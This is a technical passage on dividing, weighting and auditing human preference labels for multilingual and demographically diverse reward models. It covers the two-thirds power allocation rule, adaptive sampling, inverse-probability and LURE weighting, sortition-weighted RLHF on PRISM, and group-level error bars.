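M-RewardBench takes the preferred response in English as the correct answer in every language. This is reasonable for arithmetic, but it counts real differences in values as errors. If Indonesian speakers agree with 80% of the English labels, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will score 80%, and training it to score 95% would make its predictions of their preferences less accurate.

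A developer can separate the two by asking several native speakers to relabel a random sample of the translated comparisons:

- If they agree with the English labels and the reward model doesn't, the judgment is shared and the model is inaccurate. Labels from other languages may help.
- If they agree with each other but not with the English labels, either their values differ or the translation is bad. Someone who reads both languages should check the translation. If it is sound, only labels from speakers of that language can correct the model.
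- If they disagree among themselves, the problem is the same one that developers face within English.

The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the last case may be common. Relabelling still can't reveal differences on subjects missing from the English prompts, so the developer also needs native prompts.

### Four ways to divide 10,000 labels

Suppose 90% of an assistant's users speak one language and 10% speak another, and the developer can buy $N=10{,}000$ labels. Let $w_i$ be language $i$'s share of users and $n_i$ its number of labels. Assume that error falls as the inverse square root of the number of labels, $c_i/\sqrt{n_i}$, where $c_i$ measures how hard the language is to learn. "Error" here means only the part that more labels would remove. To minimise the average error across users, the developer solves

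$$\min_{n_1,n_2}\;\sum_i w_i\,\frac{c_i}{\sqrt{n_i}}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad n_1+n_2=N.$$

At the best split, one more label must reduce the average error by the same amount in either language. Otherwise, moving a label would help. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{w_i c_i}{2\,n_i^{3/2}}=\lambda\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n_i\propto(w_i c_i)^{2/3},$$

where $\lambda$ is that common amount. This is the two-thirds power rule. If the languages are equally hard, the split is $9^{2/3}$ to 1, or 4.33 to 1, and the smaller language gets 19% of the labels. If its error is twice as large at any given number of labels, the ratio is $4.5^{2/3}$, or 2.73 to 1, and it gets 27%.

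The table compares four rules for the harder case, with $c_1=200$ and $c_2=400$, so that errors are in percentage points.

| Rule | Labels for the smaller language | Error, larger language | Error, smaller language | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to users | 10% | 2.1 | 12.6 | 3.2 |
| Two-thirds power | 27% | 2.3 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Minimax | 80% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

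Proportional allocation produces a higher average error across users than the two-thirds rule. Switching to the two-thirds rule cuts the smaller language's error by almost five points and raises the larger one's by about a fifth of a point, because the larger language has so many labels that each additional one adds little. Even a developer who cares only about the average user should therefore give the smaller language a larger share of the labels than its share of users.

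Minimax allocation minimises the error of whichever language does worst, which matches the standard of priority to the worst represented. With these curves it makes $n_i$ proportional to $c_i^2$, regardless of how many people speak each language. It therefore gives 80% of the labels to the language spoken by 10% of users, and the formula can't settle whether that is fair. An intermediate option is to weight each language equally instead of each user, in which case the two-thirds rule assigns 61% of the labels to the smaller language.

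Labels may also cost more in one language than in another. If $k_i$ is the price of a label in language $i$, the rule becomes $n_i\propto(w_ic_i/k_i)^{2/3}$. In the harder case, doubling the smaller language's price would cut its share of the labels from 27% to 19% but raise its share of the money to about 32%.

It is an assumption that error falls as the inverse square root of the number of labels. If it fell more slowly, as the inverse fourth root, two equally hard languages would split the labels 85% to 15% instead of 81% to 19%. The developer needs to measure how error falls with more labels for its own reward model.

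### Learn the curves while collecting

Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, provide a way to do this. A learning curve shows how well a model performs for a group as its training data grows. Their method requires only the current slope of each curve:

1. Collect a starting sample from every group and measure performance for each.
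2. Estimate how much the next batch from each group would improve performance, using the most recent measurements.
3. Multiply each improvement by the weight the developer gives to the people it helps, and allow for the price of the data.
4. Buy the batch with the largest result, retrain and repeat.

This greedy method provably finds the best allocation if each extra batch helps less than the one before and data from one group doesn't change how much another group gains from its own data.

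They tested it on simulated genomes of people of European and African descent. A separate model for each group predicted who would develop a disease, and they measured performance as the average benefit per person of treating those at high risk. They designed the simulation so that prediction was easier for the African group. As a group's training data grew from 500 to 5,000 samples, performance rose from 1.69 to 2.31 for the African group and from 0.158 to 0.447 for the European group.

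A minimax rule that always sampled from the worse-performing group spent its whole budget on the European group, which performed worse at every sample size, even though extra European samples were adding almost nothing by the end. The greedy method came close to the best achievable results for a wide range of weights on the two groups. These results come from one simulated disease, but the two-language example shows how large the effect can be when people in one group disagree more. Suppose the languages are equally hard, but disagreement in the smaller one adds five points of error that more labels can't remove. Minimax then gives the smaller language 92% of the labels instead of 50%. The two-thirds rule still gives it 19%, because adding a constant error doesn't change how fast error falls as labels are added.

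### When one language's labels help another

A reward model usually shares its parameters across languages, unlike the separate genome models, so English labels also improve its Indonesian scores. The fairly small losses on translated benchmarks suggest that this transfer is substantial. Because of this transfer, the best allocation for the average user can be very unequal.

Cai and colleagues illustrate this with an invented project that labels satellite images from four countries. Images from one country cost twice as much, images from a second are half as informative about it, and every image is worth 30% as much to the other countries as a fully informative local image. Labelling the same number of images from each country gives an average performance of 18.8. The best allocation raises the average to 21.4 by spending the entire budget on the two countries with neither drawback. Performance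 in each of the two countries with no labelled images is then 17.3, up from 16.7 in one and down from 19.5 in the other.

Suppose the two languages are equally hard and a label in one is worth a fraction $t$ of a label in the other. Once $t$ exceeds $9^{-2/3}$, or about 23%, the best split also gives the smaller language none of the budget.

Relying on transfer from English would be risky for preferences. Transfer can teach a reward model that a correct answer beats a wrong one in any language, but it will also carry over English speakers' views on subjects where the smaller language's speakers disagree. The developer won't notice this if it measures transfer on translated prompts with English labels, so it should use native prompts with native labels. It should also set a minimum labelling budget for each language before optimising anything. A test set of 400 randomly chosen comparisons,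 each from a different person, keeps the standard error of a language's accuracy to at most 2.5 percentage points.

### Uncertainty for the wrong reason

An acquisition rule based on uncertainty could divide the budget without anyone setting each language's share, but a reward model may have uncertainty about a language that more labels won't reduce.

One reason is that the language model underlying the reward model may represent some languages poorly. If it saw little Yoruba in training, the numbers it computes for a Yoruba response may capture the length and a few familiar words but little of the meaning. Members of an ensemble then learn different accidental patterns from these numbers and disagree, so BALD ranks Yoruba comparisons highly. The new labels show which patterns fit those comparisons but barely improve accuracy on other Yoruba prompts. If paired Yoruba responses instead produce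 almost identical numbers, every member predicts even odds, BALD falls to zero and the language gets no labels.

Mikhailov and colleagues found signs of such a weakness in a related tool, a language model used to infer annotators' preferences from their written reasons. It succeeded 81–88% of the time in six languages but only 56% in Yoruba.

Annotators may also disagree because the candidate responses are poor. If a model writes bad Yoruba, annotators may have to choose between two clumsy answers, and their choices will be close to random or depend on grammar. The rule will then treat the topic as contested when the responses are just badly written. Wang and colleagues sensibly told annotators to penalise responses in the wrong language, but a label that rejects a response for being in English gives no information about values.

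Three checks can find the cause before the developer spends much:

1. **Translate a sample into English and score it again.** If accuracy against the native speakers' labels rises sharply, the reward model's problem is reading the language. A better base model will probably help more than extra labels.
2. **Count the comparisons in which annotators reject both responses.** Wang and colleagues offered this option and discarded any comparison for which someone used it. The developer should record the rate for each language first, because a high rate means it needs better candidates.
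3. **Buy a small random batch and measure the improvement.** If 500 labels leave accuracy on a native test set unchanged, the next 500 probably belong elsewhere, however uncertain the model remains.

The third check applies the learning-curve method to a single language. It protects against both kinds of false uncertainty because it assigns labels based on how much they improve the reward model rather than how uncertain the model is.

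None of the multilingual datasets described here used an adaptive rule to decide which language to label next. The closest is the training set that Anugraha and colleagues selected from more than three million existing examples in 125 languages. They kept an example only if a large AI model gave the recorded answer under three combinations of instruction and reasoning language. They then removed examples that a smaller model consistently got right, and sampled 100,000 of the rest, covering 72 languages. This procedure selects harder examples but does not collect new human judgments.

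Keeping only examples the large model gets right removes mistakes from mathematics data, but from preference data it removes choices the model didn't predict. Those could include choices on which speakers of a language differ from what the model learned elsewhere. A direct test of active selection would give random, uncertainty-based and learning-curve rules the same budget, collect new labels from native speakers, and report accuracy for each language on prompts those speakers wrote.

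## Reweight the data and audit the reward model

After adaptive collection, the mix of labels rarely matches the target population. A developer who recorded each label's selection probability can correct much of the imbalance by giving some labels more weight. But weights can't replace labels that nobody collected, and they help neural networks less than simple models, so the developer also needs to test the reward model on people and questions that no acquisition rule chose.

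### Weight labels by the inverse of their selection probability

In an earlier example, a majority group of 8,000 people and a minority group of 2,000 contributed 500 labels each, and weights of 1.6 and 0.4 restored their population shares. Those weights come from inverse-probability weighting. Majority members had a 6.25% chance of selection, so each of their labels stands for 16 people, while minority members had a 25% chance, so each of theirs stands for 4. Dividing 16 and 4 by ten gives weights of 1.6 and 0.4, which average 1.

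Suppose 70% of the majority and 30% of the minority choose a blunt answer over a cautious one. The unweighted labels split evenly, so a pooled reward model learns a reward gap of zero between the two answers. Weighting the labels raises the blunt answer's share to 62% and the gap to 0.49, the same as if all 10,000 people had labeled the pair.

Unequal weights cost some precision. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision, is

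$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{500\times1.6^2+500\times0.4^2}\approx735.$$

So the overall figure is about as precise as one from 735 randomly chosen people. But the minority's percentage is based on 500 labels, instead of the roughly 200 that a random sample of 1,000 would contain. This is a good reason to oversample the minority and reweight later.

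The method also works when earlier answers affect what the algorithm asks next, as Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved. Their algorithm looks at items one at a time. For each item it calculates a probability $p_t$ from the labels so far, flips a coin with that bias, and buys the label if the coin comes up heads. The estimated loss of a model $h$ after $T$ items is

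$$L_T(h)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell\big(h(x_t),y_t\big),$$

where $Q_t$ is 1 if the algorithm bought the label and 0 otherwise. An item with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times when the algorithm selects it, so on average it counts once. The estimate converges on the true loss provided $p_t$ never falls below some floor, and halving the floor doubles the error that the proof allows. Some older active learning methods lack this guarantee and can miss the best model even with unlimited labels.

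The probability of selecting a preference comparison is the product of the probabilities of choosing its prompt, its pair of responses and its annotator. The developer should log all three when the comparison is selected, because they depend on a version of the reward model that the next round will replace.

Weights can also restore the intended mix of pairs, which can affect which response scores highest. If an algorithm gave the $y$–$z$ pair 3.3% of the labels and each of the other two pairs 48.3%, weights of 10 and 0.69 would make the three pairs count equally. But the effective sample size would fall to 26% of the number of labels, so setting the mix of pairs in advance would take far fewer labels.

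### What no weight can repair

Suppose the developer never asks 5% of the population. Among everyone else, 52% choose the blunt answer, but only 10% of the people left out would. Across the whole population the figure is 49.9%, so the labels favor the blunt answer even though a slight majority prefers the other one. Reweighting can't correct this, because there are no labels from the missing people to weight more heavily, and the error can't be detected from the other labels. Reweighting also can't fill the gap when no annotator saw a pair or no candidate response expressed a viewpoint.

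Data can have gaps that don't appear in the totals. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats each comparison like a treatment in a medical trial, with the person's choice as the outcome. One condition for learning what a kind of person prefers is overlap, which means that such a person could have been shown any of the comparisons. Suppose minority members gave 20% of the labels and religious prompts made up 10% of the data, but no minority member saw a religious prompt. Both totals could match the plan, but the data would contain nothing about the minority's views on religion.

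Almost every prompt and response is unique, so no dataset can satisfy this condition for exact texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that it is enough if every combination of the features that affect people's preferences, such as topic, tone and accuracy, has some chance of appearing. A practical check is to count the labels for each combination of group, topic and response type, and look for combinations that have none.

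Prompts that annotators write themselves cause a further problem, because the developer didn't assign them and has no selection probability to record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and tend to like them. A reward model trained on those choices may learn that jargon is good for everyone. Assigning prompts at random, as in the pilot, separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of who is judging the answers.

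Many acquisition rules always take the top-ranked item, which gives every other item zero probability of being selected. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, suggest either choosing at random some fraction of the time or drawing every item with a probability that rises with its score.

Labeling a small random share of comparisons makes the correction possible, but the weighting greatly reduces the effective sample size. Suppose a rule selects the 9,000 highest-scoring comparisons from a pool of a million, and the developer adds 1,000 chosen at random from the rest. Each random label then represents 991 comparisons and gets a weight of 991, while each targeted label gets a weight of one. The effective sample size is about 1,020, so the 9,000 targeted labels add almost nothing to an estimate for the whole pool. Sampling with probabilities that rise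 gently with the score would avoid such extreme weights.

### Correcting the bias can hurt a neural network

When an algorithm draws from a fixed pool and labels each item at most once, simple inverse weights are slightly wrong, because the pool shrinks as it goes. Farquhar and colleagues derived two corrections. Let $N$ be the size of the pool, $M$ the number of labels and $q_m$ the probability with which the algorithm picked item $m$ from those remaining. Their Plain Unbiased Risk Estimator (PURE) gives that item's loss a weight of

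$$\frac{1}{N q_m}+\frac{M-m}{N}.$$

This is right on average, but it favours early labels even if the algorithm chooses at random. With 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000, the weights fall from 1.10 for the first label to 0.90 for the last. The Levelled Unbiased Risk Estimator (LURE) removes this drift:

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right).$$

For the first item picked in the same example, $v_1$ is 1 if the item was as likely to be picked as any other, 0.19 if it was ten times as likely and 9.1 if it was a tenth as likely. If the algorithm can never pick some items, both estimators omit those items' share of the loss.

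In linear regression, the weights worked as intended. A line the researchers fitted to a few weighted points came close to the line they would have got from all the data. They then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, choosing images by a randomised version of BALD. The weights again removed the bias from the estimated loss, but training with them made the network slightly worse.

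Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias in the opposite direction. A flexible network fits its training data better than it fits new data, so its training loss looks too low. Active learning selects difficult items, which makes the loss look too high. For the digits, the two biases were about the same size, so they roughly cancelled until one was removed. The researchers recommend LURE mainly for models that don't overfit much, and for evaluating a finished model, where it has little downside.

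When groups disagree, a pooled reward model has to compromise, and the weights on its training labels determine the compromise, as with the gaps of 0 and 0.49 above. Weighting should therefore matter most where people's values conflict. A reward model is a large neural network, which suggests leaving the labels unweighted, but Farquhar and colleagues didn't test a case where values conflict. A developer should therefore train with and without weights and compare the results on a random test set.

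van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, found two further problems. Large weights make results unstable. In an artificial dataset with a few scattered outliers, a classifier trained on weighted, actively chosen items had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 1.6% for random items, often because it had picked up one heavily weighted outlier.

Weighting also corrects a group's share of the data without adding information about the group. If the group's only label gets a weight of 50, everything the model learns about the group still comes from one person. In another of their tests, a simple classifier chose which items to label and mostly ignored two clusters that each held 1% of the data. With few labels, a more flexible classifier trained on that selection did worse than one trained on random items, even with correct weights. The same could happen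 if developers reuse a preference dataset to train later reward models.

### Sortition-weighted RLHF

A developer can also use weights to correct for who joined the annotator pool, although nobody knows each volunteer's chance of joining. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrow a solution from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by sortition, a lottery with demographic quotas. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, runs such a lottery among people who have already given labels.

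Many lotteries could satisfy the quotas. The method uses one called LEXIMIN, which makes the smallest chance of a seat as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. People with the same recorded traits have the same chance. Write $\pi_i$ for person $i$'s chance of a seat on a panel of $k$ people. There are two ways to use the lottery:

- **Hard Panel** draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons.
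- **Soft Panel** keeps everybody's comparisons and gives person $i$ a weight of $\pi_i$.

Both versions average the loss over each person's comparisons first, so someone who made 100 comparisons counts no more than someone who made ten. Call that average $L_i(\theta)$. For a panel $S$, the Hard Panel minimises the mean of $L_i$ over its members. Person $i$ is a member with probability $\pi_i$, so the mean over all possible panels is

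$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac1k\sum_{i\in S}L_i(\theta)\right]=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,L_i(\theta).$$

The right side is the Soft Panel's objective, since the chances add up to $k$, the number of seats. The two schemes therefore have the same objective in expectation.

An annotator's chance of a seat on the new panel, $\pi_i$, is highest for the kinds of people the pool has too few of, so we multiply by it, even though reweighting often divides by a selection probability. Suppose the pool has 500 majority and 500 minority annotators, and a panel of 100 that matches the population has 80 majority and 20 minority seats. Each majority annotator then has a 16% chance of a seat and each minority annotator a 4% chance, the same four-to-one ratio as weights of 1.6 and 0.4.

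#### The PRISM experiments

Sana and colleagues applied both schemes to the 1,394 PRISM participants who had given usable comparisons. They targeted the US adult population and set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas to within 10% of each target share had 145 people. They set no quota for people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say".

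They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, each for the same number of steps. They then tested the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in total, and ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

| Training data | People | Comparisons | Average number of the four rivals beaten |
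|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time (95% interval 60.2–63.4%) and the model trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6% of the time (56.1–59.2%). The Soft Panel model beat the unweighted model 52.0% of the time (50.6–53.4%). The order was the same for models with one and three billion parameters. On the table's measure, the Soft Panel's lead over unweighted training grew from 0.038 for the smallest model to 0.076 for the largest.

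The Hard Panel's large lead over the Soft Panel is odd, because the proof gives them the same objective on average. Better representation alone can't easily explain it. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel for the main test, and it may have done well by chance. Because the models trained for the same number of steps, training also used each Hard Panel comparison about 20 times, but each comparison in the full data only twice. The models trained on the two smallest datasets ranked first and second. When the researchers cut the steps for those two, so that all the models' parameters moved about as far, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but training still made about 12 passes through the Hard Panel's data. None of the five models was trained on data from a panel of 145 people chosen without quotas, which would have been a better control.

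The Soft Panel's lead is small, and part of it may come from giving each person equal weight, which the unweighted version did not do. The interval may also be too narrow, because questions about the same principle are related. If it were 1.5 times as wide, it would include 50%.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in PRISM's US studies, and 27 were in its UK studies. A British person could therefore fill an American quota, on the assumption that people with the same traits have similar values in both countries. Sana and colleagues report no results by demographic group, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the people who were given more weight got a model that suits them better.

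A later ICML version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and describes the correction as useful but dependent on the dataset. The Soft Panel is more competitive when restricting the data to a panel would discard much better labels. Together, the results are good evidence that changing whose labels count can change a model, but weaker evidence that demographic matching caused the improvement.

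### Hold out a random test set

Neither weights nor quotas guarantee a fair reward model, so the developer has to test the model for fairness. Before adaptive collection starts, the developer should have a random sample of people from the target population label a random sample of the prompts the assistant will receive. The developer must reserve these labels for the test and not use them in training or to guide the acquisition rule.

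If the developer's only test labels were chosen adaptively, LURE weights can correct the estimate, provided every comparison had some chance of being selected. The test annotators should be recruited separately, since a test that draws on the same pool will miss the same people.

### Report accuracy by group, with intervals

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error with every score. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent comparisons, the 95% interval is

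$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 70% accuracy and 400 comparisons, that is 4.5 points either way, so a group at 70% and another at 66% may not differ at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $\delta$ between two groups near 70%, the developer needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times2\times0.7\times0.3}{\delta^2}$$

comparisons from each. For a gap of 5 points that is about 1,300. A 10-point gap takes about 330, and a 2-point gap about 8,200. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does this calculation.

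The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, but several answers from one person are not. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small. If each person judges 20 test comparisons, and the model's successes on one person's comparisons have a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs about 3,800 labels per group, from 190 people, to match 1,300 independent labels.

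Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one will show a gap that doesn't exist. *evalci* includes Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

When most test comparisons are easy, overall accuracy can hide a large gap between groups. If the reward model is equally accurate for two groups on 90% of the test but 30 points less accurate for one of them on the contested 10%, the overall gap is only 3 points. The developer should report accuracy on contested topics separately, next to the highest accuracy achievable for each group.

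### Retrain on a random sample of equal size

To find out whether a gap between groups would exist without adaptive selection, the developer can train a second reward model, with the same settings, on an equal number of randomly chosen labels and test both models on the held-out set. If the model trained on random labels scores 72% for the majority and 68% for the minority, and the adaptive one scores 78% and 66%, selection has raised the majority's score and lowered the minority's. Van Tulder and Loog use the same comparison to decide whether another model can reuse a set of labels.

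Collecting a full random sample doubles the labelling bill. A cheaper version compares the randomly collected share of the data, perhaps 1,000 labels, with 1,000 labels drawn at random from the rest. This tests the mix of labels but may miss effects that appear only at full scale.

Both models answer the same test comparisons, so the developer should analyse the results in pairs. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

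$$\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' scores. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and the two standard errors are equal, detecting a 5-point change within a group takes about 660 comparisons instead of 1,300. The developer should train each version several times, because the random starting point can also change the results.

### Retrain without each group's labels

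To measure a group's influence, the developer removes all its labels, retrains the reward model, and counts how often the model's preferred response changes on the test set. Losing data changes any model, so the developer should compare the result with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen labels. If removing the group's labels changes 9% of preferences and removing random ones changes 4%, the extra five percentage points reflect something distinctive about the group's labels.

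A group's low influence on the reward model can be harmless. If the model is as accurate for that group as for everyone else, the group probably agrees with the others. If it is less accurate, the group was probably asked the wrong questions or outvoted by other people.

Retraining for every group takes a lot of compute, but the influence formula that Min and colleagues apply to single labels can approximate the result. It uses the gradient of the loss on a validation set to estimate how that loss would change if a label were given slightly more weight. A positive value means the label makes the model worse on the validation set. They compress the data stored for each label from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, after which the calculation takes seconds. They used the method to flag 100 suspicious labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and people who checked them judged 47 to be wrong.

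The results depend on who supplied the validation set. Min and colleagues used a set in which the preferred answers were concise to catch labels that favoured length. Similarly, a validation set made up of the majority's choices will make the minority's honest labels look harmful. A developer should run the calculation separately on each group's test comparisons, and should never delete labels on this evidence alone. Because the formula describes small changes in weight, the developer should also check it against at least one full retraining.

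### When badly served groups stop giving data

A gap that is small at the first audit can grow if the system gets its data from its users. The feedback loop from the Stanford slides has two steps, where $a_t^{(g)}$ is the quality that group $g$ receives in round $t$ and $q_t^{(g)}$ is the number of queries the group gets:

$$q_{t+1}^{(g)}\propto a_t^{(g)},\qquad a_{t+1}^{(g)}=f\big(q_{t+1}^{(g)}\big).$$

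If quality is proportional to a power $\alpha$ of the amount of data, the ratio between two groups' quality changes from $R$ to $R^\alpha$ each round. The earlier example, in which an advantage grows from 10% to 40% in 15 rounds, implies an $\alpha$ of about 1.09. With that $\alpha$, the advantage would be 25% after ten rounds, and after 30 the better-served group would have more than three times the other group's quality. These figures are illustrative, and returns to data usually diminish, which puts $\alpha$ below 1 and closes the gap.

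The gap can still grow despite diminishing returns if people's use of the system responds strongly enough to its quality. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a group that gains $b$ new users each round and keeps a fraction $\nu$ of its existing ones, where $\nu$ falls as the model's error for the group rises. If $\nu$ stays constant, the number of users settles at

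$$\lambda=\frac{b}{1-\nu}.$$

Raising retention from 70% to 85% therefore doubles the number of users. Those figures come from their experiment, in which 1,000 crowd workers retyped tweets using an autocomplete system and said whether they would keep using it. For tweets in African American English, 70% said they would keep using a conventionally trained system, and 85% said they would keep using one trained to give more weight to badly predicted examples. But the workers didn't choose the dialect they typed, and the researchers simulated later rounds from the workers' answers instead of observing whether users left.

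Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Despite this fair start, hardly anyone from one group was left after 500 rounds. Chance had given that group slightly fewer examples, and the model then improved for the other group at its expense. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds the same self-reinforcing decline when people leave because of errors, even if the developer imposes a common fairness constraint in every round.

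The loop is strongest where users supply the labels, as on public comparison sites. Paid annotators don't quit when an assistant serves their group badly, but if the prompts come from users' conversations, topics important to a group that leaves will still disappear from the data.

### When to stop

The Stanford slides recommend an automatic review when one group gets twice the quality of another. For accuracy, that threshold is far too loose. If the best-served group were at 80%, the worst-served would have to fall to 40%, which is worse than guessing. A stricter rule could work as follows:

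1. Before adaptive collection, measure each group's accuracy on the random test set, and its gap with the largest group.
2. Measure the gaps again after every round, on the same test comparisons.
3. Suspend the acquisition rule if any group's gap has widened by at least 5 points since the start and the 95% interval for the change excludes zero.
4. Also suspend it if the number of people from any group who supply labels or prompts has halved.
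5. Collect labels at random within quotas until a fresh test sample shows that the gap has closed.

The thresholds of 5 points and one half are initial suggestions that nobody has tested on a real system. With 1,300 independent test comparisons per group and a correlation of 0.5 between successive models' scores, the interval for the change extends about 3.5 points either way, so a 5-point change is clear enough to act on. A group whose true gap never changed would trigger a false alarm in at most about 4% of 15-round projects. For a group with only 200 test comparisons, the interval around a 5-point change would include zero, so more test labels are needed before continuing.

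If people from a group have already left, randomly sampling the remaining users won't recover their views. The developer will have to recruit members of that group from outside its user base and pay them for both prompts and labels.
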